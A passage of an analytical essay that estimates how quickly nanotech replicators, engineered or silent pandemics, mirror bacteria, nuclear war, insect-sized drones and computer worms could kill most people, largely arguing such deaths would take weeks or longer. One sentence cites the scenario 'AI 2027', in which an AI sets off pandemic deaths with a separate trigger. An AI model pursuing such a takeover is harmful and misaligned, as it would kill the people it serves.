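Others said that diamond wasn't necessary because engineered bacteria, or mirror bacteria (whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria), might do the same thing. That is possible, but Freitas's timetable wouldn't apply to them. If supporters replace a failed mechanism with another, they should become at least a little less confident in the scenario, and they need to estimate its speed again.

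Laboratory work has advanced since the review. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, scatter tall molecules on a silicon wafer and use each one as a tool on a flat silicon chip held above it. The usual microscope arrangement moves a single sharp tip over a surface. In 2025 they reported removing single hydrogen atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) reported adding carbon.

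The team first removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip to leave a reactive spot, then lowers the chip onto a molecule that carries a pair of carbon atoms. The pair bonds to the chip, and pulling the chip away breaks the pair's bond to the molecule. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. Placing a second pair beside the first worked 97 percent of the time. The hardest step the team measured was extending one short carbon chain next to another, which worked 84 percent of the time. Cowie and colleagues also drew an X from nine pairs.

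The sticky-finger problem therefore has a solution for this reaction on this surface, but it depends on careful preparation. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon and deposited carbon in only 54 percent of attempts, which limited them to about five planned steps in a row. A modified tool removed silicon atoms in all 163 attempts, and the team used it to carve an L about ten atoms in size. It could also remove a stray atom after a mistake, which is a first form of error correction. Both papers are preprints from a company that hopes to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues say their data are not public.

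Existing tools are still very far from being able to build a replicator. Freitas's smallest machine has 70 million atoms, which would take 35 million placements if each one added a pair of atoms. At 97 percent reliability, even a run of 100 placements would be free of errors only about one time in 20. Without a way to repair mistakes, a builder would need an error rate of about one in 50 million to have an even chance of finishing a perfect machine. A microscope that placed one pair every minute would take 66 years to finish, while Freitas allows 100 seconds.

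CBN's tools also work in a near-perfect vacuum, at 4 kelvin (−269°C) when placing carbon and at up to 77 kelvin when removing silicon. Each carbon-placing molecule delivers one pair of carbon atoms, and the operators then have to find a fresh molecule. A machine of the kind Drexler feared would have to make its own tools from leaves and soil while exposed to rain.

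## Engineered disease

Viruses and bacteria can already do much of what Freitas's replicators would have to do. They copy themselves at body temperature, in wet and dirty surroundings, using materials they find there. Because an engineered disease would start from something that works, many people who study global catastrophes take it more seriously than gray goo. But a disease that passes from person to person takes days at every step, which limits how fast it can spread.

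### From one infection to billions

Epidemiologists describe the pace with two numbers. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that each infected person infects. The generation time, G, is the average time between one person catching the disease and the people they infect catching it. If R stays the same, the time until N people are catching it in each generation is

t = G × ln N / ln R

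If each person with a hypothetical disease infects 3 others (an R of 3) after an average of 5 days (a G of 5 days), one case leads to 3, then 9, then 27. The tenth generation, at day 50, has about 59,000 new cases. Reaching 8.2 billion, the world's population, takes 20.8 generations, or 104 days. Cases double about every three days, which is close to the pace of covid in March 2020.

Making the disease more contagious shortens the time less than proportionally, because the time depends on the logarithm of R. Doubling R from 3 to 6 cuts it from 104 days to 64. To reach the whole world in a day with an R of 3, each person would have to infect three others within 69 minutes of catching the disease, but a germ normally has to multiply inside someone for a day or more before that person gives off enough of it to infect anyone else.

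The formula also ignores the slowdown that comes as an epidemic runs out of people. In the simplest model, in which everyone mixes evenly, new infections stop increasing when the uninfected share falls to 1/R, which is a third of the population here. The share z that ever catches the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

If each infected person initially infects three others on average (R = 3), about 94 percent of people would eventually catch the disease (z = 0.94). About 490 million people would never catch it, even if nobody tried to avoid it.

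### How fast Omicron spread

Omicron, a variant of the covid virus, shows how fast a disease can spread. Its ancestor may have existed in early October 2021, according to the review *SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant*. *A Systematic Review on the Emergence of Omicron Variant and Recent Advancement* records that South Africa reported it to the World Health Organization on 24 November and that 108 countries had found it by 25 December. By the end of March 2022, it had turned up in 188 countries and made up 99.7 percent of the covid samples whose genetic code laboratories had recently read.

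The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus reached England before anyone had reported it. In *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023) compared 115,622 virus genomes from around the world to work out when each chain of infection entered England. They identified at least 6,455 separate arrivals. Six of the eight largest chains were already established by 22 November 2021, when southern African laboratories first reported the variant. England confirmed its first case five days later. Arrivals before mid-December made up about 6 percent of the total but led to roughly 80 percent of England's reported Omicron infections up to the end of January.

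Even so, the wave didn't hit all of England at once. The share of people infected peaked in London in mid-December and in the north about three or four weeks later, between early and mid-January, although the two are only a few hours apart by train.

Reaching a country is also much easier than reaching its people. In January 2022 Christopher Murray, who directs a health research institute in Seattle, forecast that more than half of humanity would catch Omicron by the end of March. If he was right, Omicron, one of the fastest epidemics on record, took nearly six months from its probable origin to infect most people, while the invented disease reaches everybody in 104 days. Vaccines and earlier infections probably slowed Omicron somewhat, so a new disease might move faster.

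Earlier versions of the virus spread more slowly. The Delta variant emerged in India in mid-October 2020 and had spread around the world by early May 2021, according to research cited in *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions*. *Estimating global, regional, and national daily and cumulative infections with SARS-CoV-2* puts the number of covid infections from the start of the pandemic to 14 November 2021 at about 3.8 billion. That is fewer than one infection for every two people in almost two years, and some people were infected more than once.

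Travel bans seem to have delayed the spread of COVID-19 a little. *New Phylogenetic Models Incorporating Interval-Specific Dispersal Dynamics Improve Inference of Disease Spread* found that the virus's movement between regions slowed around early February 2020, by which time 34 countries had stopped flights from China. But by early March, 83 percent of the areas studied had reported cases.

### Fast, silent and saturating

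*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, divides extreme biological threats into three types. A fast pathogen spreads through the air from person to person and soon makes people visibly ill. A silent one spreads the same way but infects much of the population before anyone has symptoms. A saturating pathogen multiplies in the environment, and people catch it mainly from outdoor air and surfaces rather than from each other.

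| Type | Timetable in RAND's scenario | Effect on the stages of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Half of essential US workers infected by day 79 | Leaves little warning time |
| Silent | Half of the US population infected by day 44 | Conceals the spread, and might shorten the killing phase |
| Saturating | Outdoor levels stop rising within a year | Keeps the surroundings dangerous into the aftermath |

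The fast pathogen spreads more slowly than the silent one because people notice it. Patel and colleagues assume that governments impose strict controls after the first death, so they use a doubling time of 3.43 days, an estimate for covid in China's Hubei province after the authorities locked down Wuhan in January 2020. They assume that nobody tries to stop the silent pathogen, so it doubles every 1.6 days, as covid seemed to do in China after the government dropped its controls in December 2022. Changes in how China reported cases may have distorted the 1.6-day figure.

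At the same rates, and starting from one person, half of the world's population would catch the fast pathogen in about 110 days and the silent one in about 51. Both times are probably too short, because cases in RAND's model keep doubling without slowing down. Every infection in the model is also fatal. Patel and colleagues aren't confident that pathogens like these are biologically plausible. They chose near-worst cases because a defence that copes with these would also cope with something milder.

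Spreading from one percent of the population to half takes fewer than six doublings, or about 19 days for the fast pathogen and 9 for the silent one. So once mass death begins, it could proceed much faster than the totals of 110 and 51 days suggest, but still over weeks rather than hours.

### Whether the deaths could come together

For most people to die at nearly the same time, an infection would have to spread widely before it caused harm. A fast pathogen kills its early victims while it is still spreading, so others can see the danger and stay at home. A saturating pathogen would reach dangerous levels in different places at different times over a year. Only a silent pathogen could cause mass deaths close together in time, and it would face several obstacles.

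The largest is that people exposed at the same time fall ill at different times. Most of the population might be exposed at about the same time, since so many exposures happen in the last few doublings, but the delay before death varies a lot. In 1950 the epidemiologist Philip Sartwell showed that incubation periods for many diseases follow a lopsided curve, with most cases bunched together and a long tail of late ones.

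Suppose that the typical delay between infection and death is 60 days, and that the delays follow Sartwell's kind of curve with a moderate spread (a lognormal distribution with a dispersion factor of 1.5). Then 95 percent of victims would die between day 27 and day 133. Even if everyone on earth were infected at the same instant, the middle half of the deaths would take about a month. For those deaths to fall within a single day, half of all victims would have to die within 12 hours of the 60-day mark, whatever their age, health or dose, and no known infection is that uniform.

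HIV is the closest thing to a silent pandemic so far. It spread unnoticed for at least two decades before American doctors reported an unusual cluster of immune failures in 1981, and the deaths came over decades. Without treatment, people typically develop AIDS about ten years after infection, but some fall ill within two or three years and others remain well for more than twenty.

Even if the disease took equally long to kill every victim, people would die in the order they caught it, and deaths would double as fast as infections had. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI avoids this by setting off the deaths with a separate trigger, but that trigger would also have to reach everyone.

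Someone might also find the infection before it had finished spreading. Suppose each infected person gives doctors or laboratories an independent one-in-a-million chance of noticing something strange. By the time eight million people are infected, the chance that nobody has noticed is about one in 3,000. But it would then take only ten more doublings to infect everyone, or 16 days at RAND's rate.

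Even after someone notices something strange, it takes time to understand it. A private laboratory in South Africa saw an odd pattern in its covid tests on 15 November 2021, and the World Health Organization declared Omicron a variant of concern 11 days later. That was quick, but laboratories all over the world were already testing sick people for this virus. Nobody would be looking for a disease that had not yet made anyone sick, so RAND recommends routinely sequencing samples from airports and from healthy volunteers.

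Discovering the disease late could still save many lives. People who hadn't caught it could avoid those who might have it. The long delay before symptoms, which hides the infection, would also give doctors time, possibly months, to look for a treatment before most of the infected fell ill.

Uneven contact between populations is another obstacle to infecting everyone before the deaths begin. RAND's 44-day estimate assumes that people mix evenly across the United States, but Omicron took weeks longer to peak in northern England than in London. The differences would be larger between a capital city and a mountain village, or a research station that receives one ship a year. Unless the disease reached all of these places before it began to kill, people in some of them would hear of deaths elsewhere while they were still uninfected.

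These obstacles make it very hard to believe that an infection acting alone could kill most of humanity within hours. A silent pandemic that infected billions and killed them over three months would still be the worst event in human history.

### Mirror bacteria

The idea of the saturating type comes in large part from concern about mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would have all of these molecules reversed.

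*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and several people who had worked towards building such cells. Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be built within 10 to 30 years and might resist many of the body's immune defences, which often work by recognising the shapes of molecules. The microbes and viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria might fail to attack mirror bacteria for a similar reason. If so, mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water and infect animals and plants as well as people.

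Such a catastrophe might be extremely hard to survive, but it would be slow compared with a missile attack. RAND assumes the bacteria would take one year to reach their full level outdoors, as there is no comparable event from which to estimate the time. Spread by wind might take less time than that. After the Fukushima accident, traces of radioactive material crossed the equator in a little over a month, and anything that multiplies needs only a trace to start growing. How fast the bacteria would then grow in real soil, among other microbes, is unknown. RAND also assumes that people would notice quickly, as plants and animals near the source began to die, so many places could have months of warning.

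Hardly anyone argues for building mirror bacteria soon, but scientists disagree about how dangerous they would be. Much of the food in the environment has the wrong handedness for them, so they might grow slowly or starve. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" argues that they could find enough usable food. The immune system might also handle them better than feared. Both questions are difficult to settle by experiment because the decisive test would require making the organism.

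Researchers also disagree about which research should stop. Mirror-image versions of single molecules can't reproduce, and some could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues don't want to end work on these molecules, but some of it also produces knowledge that would help someone build a whole mirror-image cell.

The warning led to a series of meetings, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and another in Manchester that September. That year, a UNESCO advisory committee on bioethics also recommended a nonbinding worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons whatever their origin, so it would cover mirror bacteria made as weapons but not those made out of curiosity. In its January 2026 Doomsday Clock statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote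 that the international community still had no plan for the risk. Nobody will probably be able to build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade, so there is more time to prevent this danger than most of the others.

### Whether disease can end a species

Disease has rarely helped drive species extinct. In 2006 Katherine Smith, Dov Sax and Kevin Lafferty examined 833 plant and animal species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed as having died out since 1500. Disease had contributed to 31 of the extinctions, under 4 percent, and usually alongside other causes such as habitat loss. The true share may be higher, because biologists seldom examined the last members of a species for infections.

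The usual explanation for why an epidemic dies out before its host species does is that a disease needs hosts to spread. As it kills them, the survivors meet less often, and R, the average number of others each case infects, falls below 1. In 1950 the Australian government released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected, but the species survived. Milder strains soon took over, because rabbits that lived longer had more time to pass the virus on. The rabbits also became more resistant.

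Ecologists know of exceptions. A population may already be so small that one outbreak, or bad luck afterwards, can wipe it out. Another species may also tolerate the disease and keep infecting the rare one, however few remain. Both probably applied on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, where two native rat species disappeared within a few years after ships brought in black rats around 1900. Researchers later found a blood parasite in museum specimens of native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in earlier ones.

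The worst known loss of species to disease was caused by a fungus that attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, of which 90 were presumed extinct. Some species tolerate the fungus and carry it to others, and it can survive for a time in water. It has emptied individual streams of frogs within months, but the losses in that estimate took about fifty years.

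Humans are much safer from extinction by disease than a rat species confined to one island, because more than eight billion of us live across every continent and we can recognise an epidemic and keep away from one another. A disease that depended on human contact would probably die out while many people were still alive. A pathogen that grew in soil and water would not need human hosts to persist, so survivors could not count on outlasting it by being few and far apart.

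## Nuclear missiles and armed drones

Nuclear missiles come closer than any other existing technology to killing people across the world within hours. Governments built them decades ago and keep some ready to fire, so nothing has to multiply or spread in secret first. A large nuclear war could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people directly. In the estimates that run into billions of deaths, almost all the deaths are from famine, which would take months or years.

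### Half an hour of warning

A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take only 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), by former missile launch officer Bruce Blair, describes what the United States would do during those 30 minutes.

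| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects a missile's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and call in the available advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command explains the threat and the options |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides, while ground radars check the satellite warning |
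| 17 to 20 | The president identifies himself with a code and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20 to 27 | Crews check the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 50 to 60 | American warheads strike Russia |

That gives the president about seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service estimates less than ten. If the first missile came from a nearby submarine, it could land before he gave any order.

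The pressure to decide quickly comes mostly from the land-based missiles, because Russia knows where their silos are. These missiles take about two minutes to launch and submarine missiles take twelve, according to NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. With a 30-minute flight, that leaves at most 28 minutes to notice the attack, check that it is real and decide what to do if the response uses land-based missiles, or 18 minutes if it uses submarine missiles.

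The president doesn't have to answer so quickly, because American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could fire hours or days later. Critics of rapid launch add that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that launching on any of them would have started a nuclear war. Its defenders reply that the president can choose to wait, that nobody is likely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack, and that having both options helps deter an attack. Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues.

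People in the targeted cities would have less warning time than the president, because officials would have to believe the warning before passing it on. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told everyone in the state that a missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones, which is longer than a missile from Russia would take to land.

### How many people the explosions would kill

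*Plan A*, by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, simulates a war that starts in Europe and grows into a full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. The researchers matched weapons to likely targets and calculated the effects of each explosion using data from NUKEMAP, a website that estimates casualties from nuclear blasts. They estimated more than 90 million casualties within the first few hours.

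The Washington Examiner's *Doomsday scenario* breaks that number down into 34.1 million dead and 57.4 million injured, though people sometimes quote it as if it counted only deaths. The first three hours, when both sides use smaller weapons in Europe, account for only about 2.6 million of these casualties. Nearly all the rest come after the war escalates to long-range missiles and then to attacks on cities. The simulation leaves out deaths from fallout and other long-term effects, so the eventual toll would be much higher. Alexander Glaser, one of its creators, told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that it wasn't meant as a forecast.

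The 34.1 million deaths would be about 0.4 percent of humanity. In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers studied six possible nuclear wars and produced a much larger estimate. They assumed each war would last a week and the bombs would fall on cities and industrial areas.

| Weapons used | Size of each, in thousands of tons of TNT | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
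|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war in which bombs fall on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. It directly kills 360 million people, about ten times the figure in *Plan A*, probably because it involves more countries and all of its weapons hit urban targets. Those deaths are about 5 percent of the 6.7 billion people in the study, which used 2010 population figures.

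Each additional weapon would tend to kill fewer people, because the first ones would hit the most crowded places. In the hypothetical wars between India and Pakistan with 100-kiloton bombs, the first 250 bombs kill 127 million people and the next 250 kill only 37 million more. In the largest war, each weapon kills about 82,000 people on average. Even if every additional weapon killed that many, killing 4.1 billion people would take about 50,000 weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 warheads worldwide in January 2025, about 2,100 of them on missiles at high alert.

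William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could eventually expand the world's industry enormously, and that governments might then build far more nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had around 70,000 between them in the mid-1980s, so an arsenal of 50,000 could be built with known technology. But most of the extra warheads would have to be aimed at small towns and farming districts, which no government has had much military reason to target.

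### Famine and the dispute over soot

The right-hand column of the table depends on smoke. If many fires in a city merge into a firestorm, the hot air can carry soot very high. Sunlight then warms the soot and lifts it further, above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. It can stay there for years and dim the sun over the whole planet.

In the largest war modelled, 150 million tonnes of soot enter the upper atmosphere, and harvests of the main crops fall by about 90 percent three to four years later. The modellers assume that countries stop trading food, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country gives a survival ration to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. By the end of the second year, about 80 percent of humanity has no food. Most of these people live in places that no bomb hit. A few countries, such as Australia, do much better.

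If the model is right, a nuclear war could kill most people alive today over about two years. More than nine in ten of the deaths would be indirect.

Researchers dispute whether so much soot would rise so high, and Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the evidence. Their committee published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025). The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout, and didn't estimate deaths. It concluded that the least certain steps were the fires and their smoke, and then how societies would react. Nobody has good figures for how much burnable material most modern cities contain, and researchers don't know whether collapsed buildings burn like standing ones.

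The committee also proposed four wars as starting points for future models, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest uses fewer than half as many weapons as the war that leaves 5.3 billion people without food. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, or that a country would fire everything it had. The committee thought a country would more likely fire about half. Halving the number of weapons wouldn't necessarily halve the cooling, because once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, adding more makes less difference.

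*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a disagreement since the 1980s over whether a nuclear war would cause severe cooling. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that it would, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that the climate effects of even a successful first strike could ruin the country that launched it. Edward Teller, who helped to create the hydrogen bomb, called him a "propagandizer" and said there were too many uncertainties to know.

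Ross thinks the weapons laboratories' interests have shaped their scepticism, and he complains that they don't work with the university scientists. This may be true, but it isn't evidence of how high the smoke would go. He acknowledges that many of the university scientists have political aims too.

The two sides roughly agree on how much a given amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the climate, but disagree on how much soot would get there. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, modelled a war with 100 small bombs between India and Pakistan. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they got about the same cooling as the university scientists. But when they simulated the fires, they got 3.7 million tonnes of soot, and the vast majority of it stayed low enough for the weather to remove it. The university scientists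 replied that Reisner's team had simulated a fire in a suburb of Atlanta, which contains much less to burn than the centre of a South Asian city.

Large wildfires partly support the first half of the university scientists' argument. After fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020, sunlight lifted the smoke into the upper atmosphere, where it lasted for months. But those fires put up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot each, and even the smallest war in the table would have to put up 250 times as much. Researchers also can't tell from a forest fire how much soot a burning city would produce.

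Better data on cities would help most. *COMBUST* (2025) maps the burnable material in buildings across the contiguous United States. Other research still uses the disputed amounts. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses the 5 million and 150 million tonne cases to estimate the skin cancers that would follow damage to the ozone layer. If those amounts are too high, the cancer estimates probably are too. Ross reports that a United Nations panel plans to publish an assessment in 2027, the UN's first since 1988.

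MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with the sceptics that a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely, even after a full-scale war with today's arsenals. The evidence doesn't seem strong enough to be confident either way, so the possibility is worth taking seriously when deciding whether to store food. A nuclear winter wouldn't change how many people could die in the first few hours.

### Letting machines decide

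Herman Kahn's doomsday machine would have taken the decision away from people altogether. The Soviet Union later built a system, known in the West as the Dead Hand, that could send launch orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

Computers already do part of the work in Blair's timetable, such as predicting where the missiles will land. AI could do more of it by combining reports from satellites and radars, judging whether an attack is real, or drawing up options. If AI cut the ten minutes of checking and briefing to two, the president would have about fifteen minutes to think instead of seven.

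However, a government might use the saved minutes to fire sooner. If its rivals expected this, they might speed up their own response, and each side would then have less time to discover a mistake. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that AI could shorten the time for a decision and distort the information leaders rely on.

Automation would do little to speed up the deaths. If a computer ordered American retaliation as soon as a satellite detected a launch, the warheads would still have to fly to Russia and would arrive only about 20 minutes earlier than in Blair's timetable. The greater danger is that automation could start a war by mistake.

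In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the exhaust of five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. If Soviet missiles had been set to launch automatically on a satellite warning, the error could have started a nuclear war.

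Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects their statements, which differ in scope. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That ought to cover early warning as well as the launch order. A joint statement by President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China in November 2024 mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that narrower promise while relying on AI to warn its leaders of incoming missiles.

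The Trump administration repeated the broader American promise in May 2026. Russia said in its report to that year's Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control. The list includes no pledge from Israel or North Korea. No agreement defines what human control requires, and the major nuclear powers aren't holding talks about how to enforce it.

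The nuclear-armed states' votes at the United Nations show how far they are from accepting outside rules. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to declare that AI would not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*). Every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). The United States and Russia were among the opponents (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

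Diplomats made little more progress in 2026. A passage on AI in nuclear command was dropped from the draft agreement at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. Only Russia had opposed the passage in earlier versions, according to InDepthNews. Talks in Geneva about AI in the armed forces also ended without agreement on what to do, and the Arms Control Association (2026) reports that Russia rejected any binding measures. Later in the year, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

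The United States is replacing much of the equipment that detects attacks and carries the president's orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the whole system consists of about 250 separate systems. This gives the armed forces many places to add AI. Even if a person approved every launch, they might have no practical way to check what the software reported in seven minutes.

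### A drone for every person

Even a very large nuclear arsenal would waste most of its force on buildings and empty ground, but an attacker with small armed drones could in theory target people individually. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that deadly autonomous drones the size of insects, one for each person on Earth, would all fit in a single large aircraft hangar, so someone might build them quickly and in secret. They are describing what might become possible after AI has greatly accelerated technology.

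Their calculation is short. They allow 16 cubic centimetres for each drone, about the size of a large beetle, and make room for ten billion. That comes to

10¹⁰ × 16 cm³ = 160,000 m³

while their example of a hangar holds about 260,000 m³. However, they also give the drone's dimensions as 4 by 4 by 2 cm, which makes 32 cubic centimetres. At that size, ten billion drones would need 320,000 m³ and wouldn't quite fit. A second hangar would solve the problem, so the slip hardly matters.

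The drones' total volume is a poor measure of how hard an attack would be. All the gold ever mined would fit in a few Olympic swimming pools, but mining it took thousands of years. An attacker would have to make the drones, take them to where people live, and get them close enough to kill.

Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. At that rate, making one for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would take about 1,800 years. Even at the rate phone makers produce smartphones, about 1.2 billion a year, it would take around seven years. An AI-run industry that doubled its drone output every year would need about eleven years to get from 4.5 million a year to 8.2 billion a year. Faster doubling would shorten this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could make industry grow very fast. But factories on that scale would use large amounts of material and power,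 and would be much harder to hide than the hangar.

The drones also don't exist yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that engineers can already build agile flying robots the size of a bumblebee. The one they cite, from an MIT laboratory, weighs less than a paperclip and can hover for about 17 minutes, but it gets its power through a wire. A robot that carried its own battery, sensors and weapon would have to lift much more.

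The Black Hornet, a helicopter that soldiers use to look over walls and round corners, is one of the smallest military drones. Early versions carried only cameras, weighed about 18 grams and flew at about 5 metres a second for up to 25 minutes, so they could travel at most 7.5 km in still air. Wind would often cut that distance sharply, since the wind speed of 10 metres a second that Freitas used for drifting replicators is twice as fast as these drones can fly.

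Placing billions of drones near their victims would be harder than shipping them to the right countries. At 18 grams each, 8.2 billion drones would weigh about 150,000 tonnes, roughly what the world's airlines carry as cargo in a day. But each drone would have to start within a few kilometres of its victim. About half of humanity lives on around 1 percent of the land, or 1.5 million square kilometres. A circle with a radius of 7.5 km covers about 177 square kilometres, so this land alone would need more than 8,000 starting points. The other half of humanity is spread over the remaining 99 percent. Keeping even 8,000 sites secret for a month would be very hard.

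With one drone per person, more than half would also have to succeed. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research group in London, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Russian jamming causes many of those failures, and most civilians have no jammers. But the Ukrainian drones have skilled pilots, and their targets are often in the open.

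A similar argument followed the November 2017 release of *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute made to support a ban on autonomous weapons. In it, palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them, and a salesman boasts that $25 million worth could kill half a city. Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* that the technology was plausible, but he doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill civilians, that nobody would find a defence, and that terrorists could obtain them and organise attacks on that scale.

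Russell and three colleagues answered that autonomous weapons are different because they don't need a person to control each one. A small group could launch as many as it could afford, which remains the best reason to worry about them. Stop Killer Robots reports wide support at the United Nations for action on these weapons (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), although a General Assembly resolution can't ban them.

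The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence for both sides. Governments now make cheap attack drones by the million, which supports Russell. But armies have found defences, some as simple as nets hung over roads, which supports Scharre. Both men were arguing about attacks on part of a city, whereas an attack on most of humanity would have to work almost everywhere on the same day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think drones may favour attackers, because defending against a swarm now costs far more than making and flying one. That may be true for an army in the field, but most civilians already have walls and a door to protect them, and Americans spend nearly 90 percent of their time indoors. A drone the size of a beetle couldn't easily get through a closed window. This protection would be very uneven, because homes in hot countries often have open windows and many people live in tents or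 shacks. If the attacks didn't all start at once, people who hadn't yet been attacked could hear the news and shut themselves in. They would then be safe from the drones only until they ran out of water or food.

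## Failures that spread through power grids and computer networks

People sheltering at home still depend on electricity and piped water, which can fail across a whole country within seconds. Such failures, and similar ones in computer networks, have so far killed few people, partly because most services came back before people's reserves ran out.

### From one computer to 75,000

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers. The researchers counted nearly 75,000 infected computers, about 43 percent of them in the United States and 12 percent in South Korea,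 and thought the true number was higher. Code Red, a worm from 2001, infected more than 359,000 computers, but the number of infections took about 37 minutes to double.

Every computer Slammer infected was running Microsoft database software with the same flaw. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, but the owners of these computers hadn't installed it.

At its initial pace, the worm would have gone from one computer to 75,000 in a little over two minutes. It slowed because its many copies clogged the connections it was using, and because it was running out of computers to infect. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within an hour. That relieved the congestion, but nearly every vulnerable computer was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that people can't respond at this speed, so defences have to be automatic. They also thought that if the worm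 had spread for only ten minutes and then stopped, just identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days.

Slammer contained no destructive code, but the congestion it caused disrupted flights and cash machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) adds that terminals for recording emergency calls failed in Bellevue, Washington. Restarting an infected computer removed the worm, but the computer could be reinfected until its owner installed Microsoft's patch. Nobody seems to have measured how long the whole cleanup took.

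### One faulty update

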